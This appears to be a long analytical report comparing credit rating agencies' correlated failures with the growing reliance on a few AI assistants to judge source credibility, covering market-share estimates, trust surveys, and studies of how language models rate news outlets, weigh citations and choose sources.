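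Private credit, in which companies borrow directly from investment funds and insurers, offers a more recent test. Many of these loans carry private ratings, which only the issuer and a few investors see. Insurers use these ratings to work out how much capital they need. Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of them, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). American insurance regulators compared private ratings with their own staff's assessments and found that smaller agencies' ratings were notably higher on average, according to press coverage included in a document from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. The rating agency Kroll (KBRA) rejected the research as statistically unsound. If the regulators are right, new competitors have gained business in the way we would expect when issuers shop for the best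 rating.

### Judges who disagree

Several agencies also rate companies' environmental and social conduct, and these agencies disagree widely. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of them in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between any two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, while the correlation between Moody's and S&P's credit ratings is above 0.9.

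Most of the disagreement (56%) arose because the agencies measured the same thing in different ways. Another 38% came from differences in which topics they covered. Only 6% came from agencies valuing topics differently, for example when one gave more weight to carbon emissions and another to working conditions. A rater with a good overall opinion of a company also tended to score it well on individual topics, so even the separate scores were not fully independent of each other.

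Agencies that rate companies' social conduct disagree more often, so they are less likely to fail together, and an investor who consults two of them will quickly see that at least one score is doubtful. But a company can advertise whichever score flatters it. Credit analysts can eventually check their ratings against defaults, but no comparable event shows whether a company deserved its social conduct score. Credit ratings therefore correlate highly partly because the agencies are roughly right about most bonds, which made their agreement on CDOs more convincing than it should have been.

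### What changed after the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. It also created an SEC office to examine the rating agencies every year and required them to disclose more about their methods and past performance. But it left the issuer-pays model largely unchanged, as Insurance Journal (2011) noted. Senator Al Franken had proposed that a public board choose which agency rates each complex product, which would have ended issuers' shopping for favorable ratings on those products. Congress asked the SEC to study the idea, but the SEC never adopted it.

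One reform failed almost immediately. The act exposed agencies to lawsuits over ratings quoted in official bond documents, so they refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules still required such quotations for many bonds backed by loans, and sales of those bonds stalled. Within days the SEC told issuers they could leave the ratings out. Investors kept buying rated bonds, and the agencies avoided that liability.

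The three leaders' share of outstanding ratings fell only from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.2% at the end of 2023. Their share fell much more in new American mortgage bonds, the market where they had failed. In 2023, two smaller agencies, DBRS and KBRA, rated 44% and 41% of those bonds by value, while Moody's rated 7%.

Elsewhere, private contracts have helped the big three agencies keep their position. Many investment funds' guidelines still require ratings from them, the SEC found, and some bond indices include only bonds that particular agencies have rated. Funds that copy such indices have to follow the same restriction, and index funds' share of assets in American long-term funds rose from 21% in 2011 to 43% in 2021. So removing ratings from federal rules did not end reliance on them, much as Google has so far kept its lead despite the end of its exclusive contracts.

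### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI assistants resemble the agencies most closely in how they could fail. A few companies build them from overlapping data with similar methods, and researchers have found that language models often make the same mistakes. A user who sees two assistants agree that a website is reliable may be in the position of an investor with two triple-A ratings. An assistant could also repeat Moody's mistake with CDOs if it relied on a web page that another assistant had written.

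Bond issuers usually pay the agencies that rate them, but a newspaper doesn't normally pay an AI company to judge its credibility. The most direct conflict of interest is therefore missing, though advertising in assistants could create a similar one. Users who want to believe a story can still ask one assistant after another until one confirms it, and they will succeed more easily if the assistants make independent mistakes.

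No general law requires people to follow an assistant's verdict either, and a person who stops trusting one can ignore it. This makes forced selling like that after the downgrades unlikely. But private rules can also create reliance, as bond indices and fund guidelines do with credit ratings. A social network or an employer could require an assistant's approval before showing a post or accepting a source, and many people would then depend on its verdicts without having chosen to.

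The greatest disadvantage for users of AI, compared with users of credit ratings, is the lack of feedback. A default is a public event with a date, and American rating agencies must publish statistics on how their ratings performed. Even so, rising house prices hid the faults in mortgage ratings for years. No comparable event tests an AI assistant's verdict on a news site, and assistants give most of these verdicts in private conversations. Outsiders can't easily compare them with anything, as with the private ratings that insurers use.

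## Who people ask: the audience of AI assistants

The audiences of AI assistants are hard to compare because most figures are estimates from private data firms. In 2026, these estimates put the market share of the leader, OpenAI's ChatGPT, anywhere from under half to more than four-fifths. Rating agencies are easier to compare because American regulators publish a count of each agency's outstanding ratings.

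That range makes a big difference to the effective number of assistants. If the leader's share is s, it contributes s² to the concentration index and rivals add to that, so the effective number can't be higher than 1/s². That limit is about 1.5 for a share of 81% and 4 for a share of 50%. With a 50% share, the market would approach the limit if many tiny rivals split the other half, but the effective number would be 2 if one rival had all of it.

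### Sessions, users and visits

The marketing firm Graphite gives the highest estimate of ChatGPT's share, just over 81% of sessions across six assistants in September 2026 (61.35 billion of roughly 76 billion), according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). No rival reached 10%. A session is one period of use on a website or in an app, so someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts ten times as much as someone who opens Gemini once.

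Sensor Tower, a firm that sells data on apps, gives a much lower estimate. It counts the different people who use each assistant on the web or a phone. ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March, according to the firm's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4%, Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude had about 10.3%, according to *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026).

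Most people who use assistants may still use ChatGPT, even though its market share is below 50%. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's monthly totals as more than 1.1 billion users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each total by the assistant's share gives about 2.4 billion, so Sensor Tower seems to have added up the users of all the assistants, counting anyone who uses two of them twice. If ten people all used both ChatGPT and Gemini, each assistant would have a 50% share even though all ten people used it.

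ChatGPT also has the highest use per person of the three assistants. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) put average monthly use at about 215 minutes per person for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. ChatGPT has 55% of the three assistants' users by Sensor Tower's count, but if those averages apply to all of those users, it accounts for 71% of the time spent on the three.

Similarweb, another data firm, tracks visits to websites. Its *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) describes a market that has "fragmented into a three-way race", with ChatGPT's share of visits falling from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. ChatGPT's share had recovered slightly to 56.6% by October, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of Similarweb's data. Gemini had 24.7% of visits that month, Claude 11.7%, and four smaller assistants the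 rest.

| What is counted | ChatGPT's share | Effective number of assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on websites and in apps, September 2026 | 81% | 1.5 |
| Visits to websites, October 2026 | 57% | 2.5 |
| Users of each assistant, May 2026 | 46% | about 3.2 |

Graphite also used Similarweb's data, so the gap between 81% and 57% must come mostly from apps. Websites account for about a seventh of the sessions Graphite counted. Subtracting September's web visits from Graphite's totals leaves ChatGPT with roughly 84% of app sessions.

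The app figures are also the hardest to check. An earlier edition of the study, Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, compared Similarweb's estimates of web traffic with eight sites' own records and found that they mostly moved together, but it had no such records for apps. A web visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, while an app session has no such fixed cutoff, so someone who keeps glancing at an app may add several sessions where a website would record one visit. The study's author also disclosed a financial interest in showing that AI use is large, since Graphite sells marketing services for it.

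The best measure depends on the question. Sessions and time are probably closer than user counts to the number of questions each assistant answers, which is what matters if it gives wrong verdicts. User counts are better for finding out how many people ever get answers from another assistant.

All three measures are also incomplete. Momentic's figures exclude Meta AI, which people use inside Facebook and WhatsApp, and Chinese assistants such as Doubao. They also don't show differences between countries. In September, ChatGPT had 68% of visits in Britain, Gemini was slightly ahead of ChatGPT in Italy, and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek had 32% in Russia.

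The most important omission from all estimates of chatbot shares may be Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Similarweb estimated that they appear in more than 43% of searches in the United States. People who read one get an answer from an AI system without choosing an assistant. Counting AI Overviews would raise Google's share and lower ChatGPT's, but it might not make the market less concentrated, because about nine in ten searches go through Google.

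The companies' own totals are simpler, but they aren't directly comparable. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July, according to Momentic. Alphabet said in October that Gemini had passed 1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). A monthly total includes people who opened the app only once in the month, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than the difference between these totals.

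### How many people could get a second opinion

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers' browsing for *Beyond Search* and found that about half used a language model. Around 40% of those used more than one. They wrote that the market appeared "healthy" because new assistants were entering it and people were trying them.

Few people use all three leading assistants. Similarweb figures published by Salience show 494 million people using ChatGPT, 310 million using Gemini and 86 million using Claude, but only 29 million using all three. These totals are close to Similarweb's counts of website visitors, so they probably omit people who use only the apps. A third of Claude's users use all three assistants, compared with 6% of ChatGPT's. The people who could most easily compare several assistants are therefore a small part of ChatGPT's audience.

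People who use two assistants may not ask both the same question. Someone who writes code with Claude and asks Gemini about the news, for example, still gets only one assistant's answers on each subject. Even when a person asks both, the second answer helps only if the second model is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong.

People use search engines more often than AI assistants. Gholami and colleagues found that people used a language model in 7% of browsing sessions, and used one without also using a search engine in fewer than 2%. The volunteers chose when to use each, so using both doesn't show that they were checking the assistant's answers. Most switches were from search to the assistant, and people who made that switch tended to stay with it.

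### How much of this use is credibility judgment

Most conversations with assistants aren't about whether to believe a source. Graphite cited a study of about a million ChatGPT messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Users asked for information or advice in 52% of them, asked ChatGPT to do something, such as rewrite an email, in 35%, and did neither in 14%. Even the 52% includes questions that don't involve judging a source, such as how to make a budget.

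Graphite used that percentage to estimate how much assistants compete with search engines. It estimated that Google's share of search and similar questions had fallen from 89% in 2023 to 71% in late 2025, while ChatGPT's had reached 20%. Graphite dropped the comparison from its November 2026 update because it could no longer make it reliably, according to *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026).

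The best direct evidence on whether people ask chatbots to judge credibility is about news. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people surveyed used chatbots for news each week, and only 1% called them their main source of news. Among the weekly users, a third (about 3% of everyone surveyed) asked about a source's reliability, 42% asked follow-up questions about a story, and 35% asked for the latest news.

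The 3% is a low estimate of how many people rely on a chatbot's judgment of sources. Someone who asks for the latest news also accepts the chatbot's choice of which outlets to believe, even without asking about them. The survey also didn't cover people who ask whether a health claim is true or an online shop is trustworthy.

About 17% of the youngest group used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest, and use was highest among people who follow the news closely. Close followers of the news probably know more than most about which outlets are reliable, and may notice a bad answer that a less interested person would miss. If people who rarely read the news start using chatbots for it, more users may have nothing to compare the answers with.

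Fewer than half of people who use chatbots for news say they regularly click through to the original source. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through. The true share may be lower, because people tend to overstate good habits in surveys. Those who click are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about the source.

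AI assistants often answer without linking to a source. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT cited a source for only 6.8% of American prompts in May 2026, though this was more than four times the rate eleven months earlier. Many of the other prompts, such as requests for help with writing, needed no source.

### Trust and use

The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of everyone surveyed. Countries where more people trusted chatbots for news also had more people using them. Trust and use were considerably more strongly correlated for chatbots than for social media.

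The difference could have several causes. People who already trust chatbots may be more willing to try them. People may come to trust chatbots by using them, or those who get bad answers may stop using them. Interest in technology could increase both trust and use without either affecting the other. The Reuters Institute leaned towards the first explanation, because getting news from a chatbot is still a deliberate choice, while people often come across news on social media by accident. But its survey measured trust and use at the same time, so it can't show which causes which.

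Whether trust leads to use, or use also leads to trust, matters for cumulative advantage. If trust leads to use but not the reverse, chatbots will run out of new users once they have reached everyone who already trusts them. If use also leads to trust, each new user becomes another person who may recommend the chatbot, as in Goldman's arithmetic, whether or not its judgments of news are accurate.

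An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some people a reason to use an assistant and then measuring their trust. Allcott and colleagues ran a similar test on search. They paid Google users to try Bing, and most of those who kept it had found it better than they expected. That suggests use can create trust, but most people went back to Google, and all of them could see the search results they were judging.

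### What helps the leaders

Search engines improve by learning from what their users click, and assistants may also improve as providers learn from users' conversations. But having more users has not been decisive so far. In May 2025 ChatGPT had 56 times as many web visits as Claude, and by October 2026 the ratio had fallen to about five. If a large audience had been essential for building a good assistant, Claude could hardly have narrowed the gap so quickly.

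One reason may be that assistants can improve at some tasks without data from users. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that AI systems are so good at programming partly because developers can readily test whether a program works. Developers can rarely test judgments of credibility this way. More data from users might not help much with these judgments either, since users can tell a provider which answers they liked but often don't know which were true.

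Default settings have mostly helped Gemini, a challenger to ChatGPT. Similarweb attributed Gemini's growth to Google's own products, including its search engine, the Android phone system and its office software. Gemini took most of the share that ChatGPT lost. But Google already dominates search, so the more even split among chatbots partly reflects its existing power. The American court's limits on default contracts now cover Gemini, but Google doesn't need a contract to put Gemini in its own apps.

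Stored history could do more than a default setting to keep people using the same assistant. An assistant that keeps earlier conversations may have a record of its user's job, health problems and political views, and someone who switches has to explain it all again. People lose little by changing search engines, but leaving an assistant should get harder with each month of use. Stored history could also affect credibility judgments, because an assistant with a record of its user's beliefs can more easily give the verdict the user would like.

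Computing costs favour companies that are already rich. Forethought expects AI to do a growing share of the work of building tools that help people find out what is true, so anyone willing to spend enough on computing could quickly build a strong one. Small organisations with good intentions may be unable to afford that much computing. The change could also remove a safeguard. Building a good tool for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Computing power, however, is available to anyone with the money to buy it.

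Advertising may widen the gap in resources. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, according to Huang, and by May ChatGPT was showing more than seven times as many as in March. A larger audience brings in more advertising money, which can pay for more computing, much as Google's advertising income pays for its search engine.

### What limits them

Users have been quick to leave an AI assistant over company conduct they can see. After OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, the rate at which Americans uninstalled ChatGPT peaked at about 200% above average in the second week of March 2026. Huang wrote that many appeared to move to Claude, whose maker had declined a partnership with the Pentagon. Visits to Claude doubled between February and March and kept rising until May, so the new users did not simply go back to ChatGPT.

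TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* suggests that people haven't used any one chatbot long enough to become very loyal. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it after six months, up from 25%. This increase helped Claude take users from the leader, but if other assistants also keep more of their users, the next challenger will find it harder to do the same.

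Prices are also falling. Momentic reported that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model Anthropic released in October 2026, costs developers $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At these prices, a newspaper or a library could offer its own assistant without training a model. This would spread the audience over more assistants, but many of those assistants might run on the same few models and give the same verdicts.

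*Open-weight* models offer more independence, because anyone can download and run them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. A lag that short should matter little to someone checking whether a website is reliable.

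But a model nearly as good as the leaders' doesn't automatically attract users. DeepSeek, which also publishes its models' weights, had 12% of web visits after its launch drew attention in early 2025. By that October it had about 4%, and has stayed near that level. An open-weight model may limit the leaders more by giving other companies an alternative than by winning a large audience itself. Its users would still depend on whoever trained it, unless someone retrained it on different material.

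Visits to smaller assistants fell between April and October 2026, by 27% for Elon Musk's Grok, 39% for Microsoft's Copilot and 43% for Perplexity. Over the same period, the combined share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rose from 90% to 93%. Copilot's figures are hard to interpret because people mostly use it inside Windows and Microsoft's other products. Still, the market seems to have moved from one dominant assistant towards three large ones.

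News may be an exception. In *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* (2026), the data blogger locaihost_data reports that ChatGPT supplied 83.5% of the visitors that chatbots sent to a typical university website in September, but only 39.6% of those sent to news sites. Perplexity did better with news than elsewhere. These figures count clicks, so they reflect people who check a source more than those who read an answer and stop.

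### Whether early trust lasts

Forethought warns of "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and widely used tools gain trust, so a mediocre tool that arrives early could keep its position after better ones exist. An assistant could also strengthen its position by favouring the company that built it when people ask which assistants are reliable. Forethought thinks an early, imperfect tool built for ordinary commercial reasons is a more likely problem than one built to manipulate people, and it considers trust lock-in the central danger for tools that track misinformation.

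Changes in web visits are evidence against a strong version of this argument. Monthly visits to the seven assistants in Momentic's data grew by 2.25 billion between October 2025 and October 2026. ChatGPT began with 73% of these visits, so it would have gained about 1.6 billion if the new visits had been divided in proportion to existing ones, as in the Pólya urn. Instead, its visits fell slightly. ChatGPT's share of users also fell, from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower data reported by Digital Applied (2026).

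The evidence from sessions is weaker. Graphite estimates that ChatGPT's share of sessions fell only from 89% in late 2025 to 81% in September 2026, and the later count included DeepSeek, which the earlier one had left out. People may try new assistants on the web while still using their usual ones on their phones. ChatGPT has not shrunk much on any of these measures. It lost share mostly because its rivals grew faster, so the people who trusted it early may well still do so.

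Market shares are also hard to use as a test of Forethought's argument because people choose an assistant for many reasons. Similarweb attributes much of Claude's growth to developers and other heavy users, who can see whether its code runs. If people carry their trust over from tasks they can check, they will ask about a newspaper using the assistant they already use for work. An assistant that was better at judging newspapers would then gain few users unless it was also better at other tasks.

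Forethought's main remedy is to make these tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can measure how they behave and settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It also argues that people who worry about lock-in should not avoid building early tools, since some tool will have the first-mover advantage anyway. Audits could give users a reason to switch that their own experience can't. The Americans who deleted ChatGPT in March were reacting to news about a contract, and they would have needed similar news about how it judges newspapers to leave for that reason.

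## Which sources and claims language models favour

Researchers have begun testing how models judge newspapers, which is hard for users to test themselves. A model can come to favour a source through its training text, which includes what people have written about particular outlets. It can also favour a source when it searches the web, because it turns the question into search queries, fetches and ranks candidate pages, and writes its answer from the few it keeps.

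The sources a model rates as trustworthy can differ from the sources it cites. A model may have learned that the BBC is trustworthy and still never cite it, because its search step can't fetch BBC pages.

### Rating news sites

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, gave models only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. The current version of the paper covers nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model rated a site's credibility from 0 to 1, or declined if it didn't know the site. They compared these ratings with a list combining six sets of human ratings, mostly by professionals.

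On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, any two models' ratings correlated at 0.79 on average, but a model's ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.50. Because the models agree so closely, consulting a second one adds little. By the standard formula for averaging correlated ratings, combining all nine models would raise the correlation with the experts from 0.50 to about 0.55. It would rise to about 0.87 if each model had disagreed with the experts independently. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models learned from the same descriptions of these sites. Not every disagreement is a model's mistake, since experts can be wrong too.

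Larger models more often declined to rate a site, especially an unpopular one, while smaller models tended to guess. Five of the nine mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Declining is better than guessing, but people most need help with small, unfamiliar sites.

Compared with the experts, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning American sites over right-leaning ones. Telling a model that it was a Republican or a Democrat nearly always shifted its ratings towards that side.

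Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against set criteria. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard called unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini called 32% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models were most likely to make this mistake with right-leaning outlets.

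Almost half the sites in this test were unreliable, which makes a model that rejects too many sites look more accurate than it would if unreliable sites were rarer. Suppose a model catches 95% of unreliable sites and wrongly rejects 32% of reliable ones, and that one in ten of the sites people ask about is unreliable. Out of 100 sites it would reject about 38, and only nine or ten of those would be unreliable. The actual proportion may be higher, because people probably ask most about sites they already doubt.

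Reading the homepage made little difference to accuracy. On a measure where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the page and 0.78 with only the address, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Loru and colleagues conclude that models may rely more on associations from training than on assessing the content. Relying on such associations can be reasonable, since Goldman advised novices to use reputation too. But a user would be wrong to assume that the verdict comes from a fresh inspection of the site.

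Many users would otherwise rely on their own judgment, which may be worse. Loru and colleagues had 50 people and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash assess Italian news sites using the same structured procedure. On the 27 sites that both assessed, the people's verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The Gemini system identified every unreliable site but again did poorly on the reliable ones.

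### Names, citations and precise numbers

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) measured the effect of reputation by changing only the outlet's name at the top of a page. Liao and Cao made screenshots of six mundane news articles under the names of eight outlets and asked models that can read images whether each showed a credible news source. For their main test model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the average scores correspond to a 99.8% chance of answering yes when the page carried the name of The New York Times and 1% when it carried that of the National Enquirer.

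These scores correlated at 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating organisation, though eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate. The Daily Mail was an exception, scoring about 81% despite a low rating. The name should matter a lot here, because the question was about the source. More worryingly, when Liao and Cao also varied the article, between a well-sourced version and one with warning signs, the name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. The name's influence was generally stronger in larger models. Liao and Cao also cite a study of twelve text-only models, by Khan and colleagues, in which such preferences persisted even when the models were explicitly told to ignore the source.

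A citation can change a model's answer whether or not the cited work exists. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built AuthorityBench, a test with 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It pairs true and false claims with real and invented citations, and also presents each claim without one. All seven models tested made more errors on average when a claim came with a citation. The worst combination was a true claim with an invented citation, which raised error rates by between 3 percentage points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22 (Llama 3.1 8B), with a rise of 20 for GPT-5.4 mini. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference.

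This doesn't look like simple deference, because a model that accepted every cited claim should do better on true claims. Invented citations reduced errors on false claims by 7 to 14 points in Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These three models seem more likely to reject any claim that has a citation. Some of that may be reasonable, since half the citations came from a different field than the claim. In three other models, invented citations slightly increased errors on false claims, which fits deference better.

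Language models seem to trust precise numbers more than they should. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest and backed its estimate with statistics, which in some versions were impossible. For instance, it claimed to know the figure to within 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when the real margin of error would be about 2 points.

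When the models reviewed that claim alone, they spotted the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method raised the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the margin in 29% of its written reasoning but still endorsed the source in about half of those cases. In a marketing example, the models rarely recognised the flaw even when they reviewed it alone, so they had less ability to spot it that they could then fail to use in the group chat.

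Pradhan and Goley also tried telling the models exactly which statistical checks to make. Every model that then gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less weight to valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but the term slightly overstates the effect for some models. For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the weight on the dissenting source fell by 0.39 when its statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate entirely. However, a user would need to know what was wrong with a source before writing such a checklist.

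### Which outlets an assistant can reach

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to each of six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 and collected 12,600 responses. Their Stanford-led audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, drew its questions from same-day BBC reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, so the chatbots had to search for most of the answers. The figure for the share of responses that cited the BBC comes partly from a summary by Stanford HAI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

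| Chatbot | Correct answers | Responses citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0% |

Claude never cited the BBC and still got 90% of the questions right, so other sites must have carried most of the same facts. The Gemini figures may be too low because many of Gemini's citations are redirects that hide the final address. In a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the researchers removed the answer options.

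The BBC uses its website's robots.txt file to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay out, and it has threatened legal action against companies that copy its work anyway. Suzgun and colleagues think this probably explains much of the gap between chatbots. Companies that obey the file lose access to BBC pages, and Grok's higher rate may mean only that its maker collects pages more freely. Suzgun and colleagues also cite the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found no trace of the BBC in ChatGPT's answers about British news and linked this to licensing deals. A widely trusted outlet can therefore be missing from an assistant's sources even if no model has judged it unreliable.

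Accuracy also varied by language, at 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the others. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site overall, and more than any Hindi news outlet even when answering questions in Hindi. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10 to 12% and answered 10%. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

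Over 70% of the errors occurred because the search found nothing useful, or found a page on the right topic with different details. Chatbots rarely misread a correct source once they had it. They were easier to mislead through the question. When the researchers added a small falsehood to questions about American and Canadian news, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, with GPT-5 lowest and Grok 4 highest. Someone who asks about a false story may well include part of it in the question, though newer models may handle such questions better.

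### How citations spread across sites

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten Chinese and Western assistants the same questions and collected 17,211 citations of 6,356 sites. Each assistant's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. The most concentrated assistant therefore had an effective number of sources of at most 40. On average, two assistants shared about six or seven of their top 20 sites. Much of the difference was between Chinese and Western assistants, so two Western assistants probably share more.

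The Chinese assistants also cited sites owned by their parent companies at 6 to 14 times the baseline rate. An assistant's owner can place its own publications in the answers, just as Google can place Gemini in its own apps.

Other studies used the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality from the Music Lab. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reported 0.65 for ChatGPT and 0.60 for Gemini. On commercial questions, *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reported 0.68 for ChatGPT and 0.72 for Gemini. The two studies rank the assistants in opposite orders, so the choice of questions seems to matter about as much as the choice of assistant.

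*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from real users' conversations in spring 2025, about 9% of which were to news outlets. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most, Google's cited the Indian site Indiatimes and Perplexity's cited the BBC. Someone who consults all three would therefore see more outlets, though several may be repeating the same report.

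### Counting claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted claims instead of sites. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and K-pop, and phrased each request in 200 ways. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a second model grouped claims that implied each other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one claim, separate from "The Berlin Wall fell", which doesn't imply the year.

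They then calculated an effective number of claims as

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. This formula gives rare items more weight than the concentration index does. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give an effective number of 2.8 instead of 2.6. Rare claims also take longer to turn up, so samples of equal size would make a varied system look less varied than it is. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how complete each sample was and trimmed the models' samples to the same level.

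Newer models generally made a wider range of claims than older ones, except in Alibaba's Qwen family. Models answering from memory averaged an effective number of about 940 claims per topic, and giving them web pages added about 660. Every system still made a narrower range of claims than a basic Google search for the topic's name, where the top 40 results held 3,110 effective claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the best of the models.

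Hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic, so a single user may lose nothing by asking GPT-5, but a population would lose the variety that comes from different people opening different pages. The measure also doesn't account for whether claims are true. Smaller models made a wider range of claims than larger ones, and some of that variety could come from errors.

Retrieval widened the range of claims more for topics about some countries, including the United States, than for others. The models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language edition for five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues compared. The researchers asked their questions in English, so this result is less surprising than the chatbots' reliance on English pages for questions in Hindi.

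Models can also give a narrow range of answers to a single question. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models always gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. One hundred requests for a piece about a famous physicist produced only about 6% of the names on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Asking for alternatives brought out more answers but left a substantial gap.

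None of those answers is wrong, and Kirsten and colleagues accept that people often need a standard answer. Someone who asks whether a website is reliable wants one verdict. But if the assistant gives every user the same two facts about the site, few will come across a third fact that might have changed their minds.

### How a cited source could gain more citations

When an assistant cites a page, the page could gain more links and so more citations, as it would from a high search ranking. The effect would be weaker than in search, though, because most people who get news from chatbots don't regularly click through to the sources.

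Copying may matter more, because people write new pages using assistants' answers, and later assistants can find those pages or train on them. Suppose 60% of independent pages say that Indians make up 10% of merchant sailors, the rest say 7%, and an assistant always repeats the more common figure. If half of all new pages take their figure from the assistant, 80% of new pages will say 10% (all of the pages that copy the assistant and 60% of the others), even though there has been no new count. Khurana and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which repetition by less credible sources reversed models' preference for institutional ones. Wright and colleagues warn that AI-written pages could erase the variety that retrieval now adds.

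New outlets would start at a disadvantage, since larger models are more influenced by familiar names and more likely to decline to rate unfamiliar sites. Users may not correct this. In 1,534 comparisons where people chose between two answers that both cited news, Yang found no significant link between their choice and the outlets' quality or political leaning.

Whether leads grow depends on how strongly past citations attract new ones, which is the exponent *a* in the earlier model. Researchers could estimate *a* by giving randomly chosen pages a few extra citations and tracking how many more they receive, as van de Rijt's team did with donations on Kickstarter. This experiment wouldn't show how long a lead would last if a publisher blocked crawlers or a company signed a different licensing deal.

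## Fact-checking on X: Grok, Perplexity and Community Notes

People usually ask an AI assistant about a source in private, but on X many do it in public. They reply to a post they doubt, tag Grok (Elon Musk's AI assistant), and ask whether the post is true. About a minute later, Grok's answer appears beneath the question. Perplexity, a search assistant from another company, has an account that works the same way. These exchanges leave a public record of what people doubted and what answer they got.

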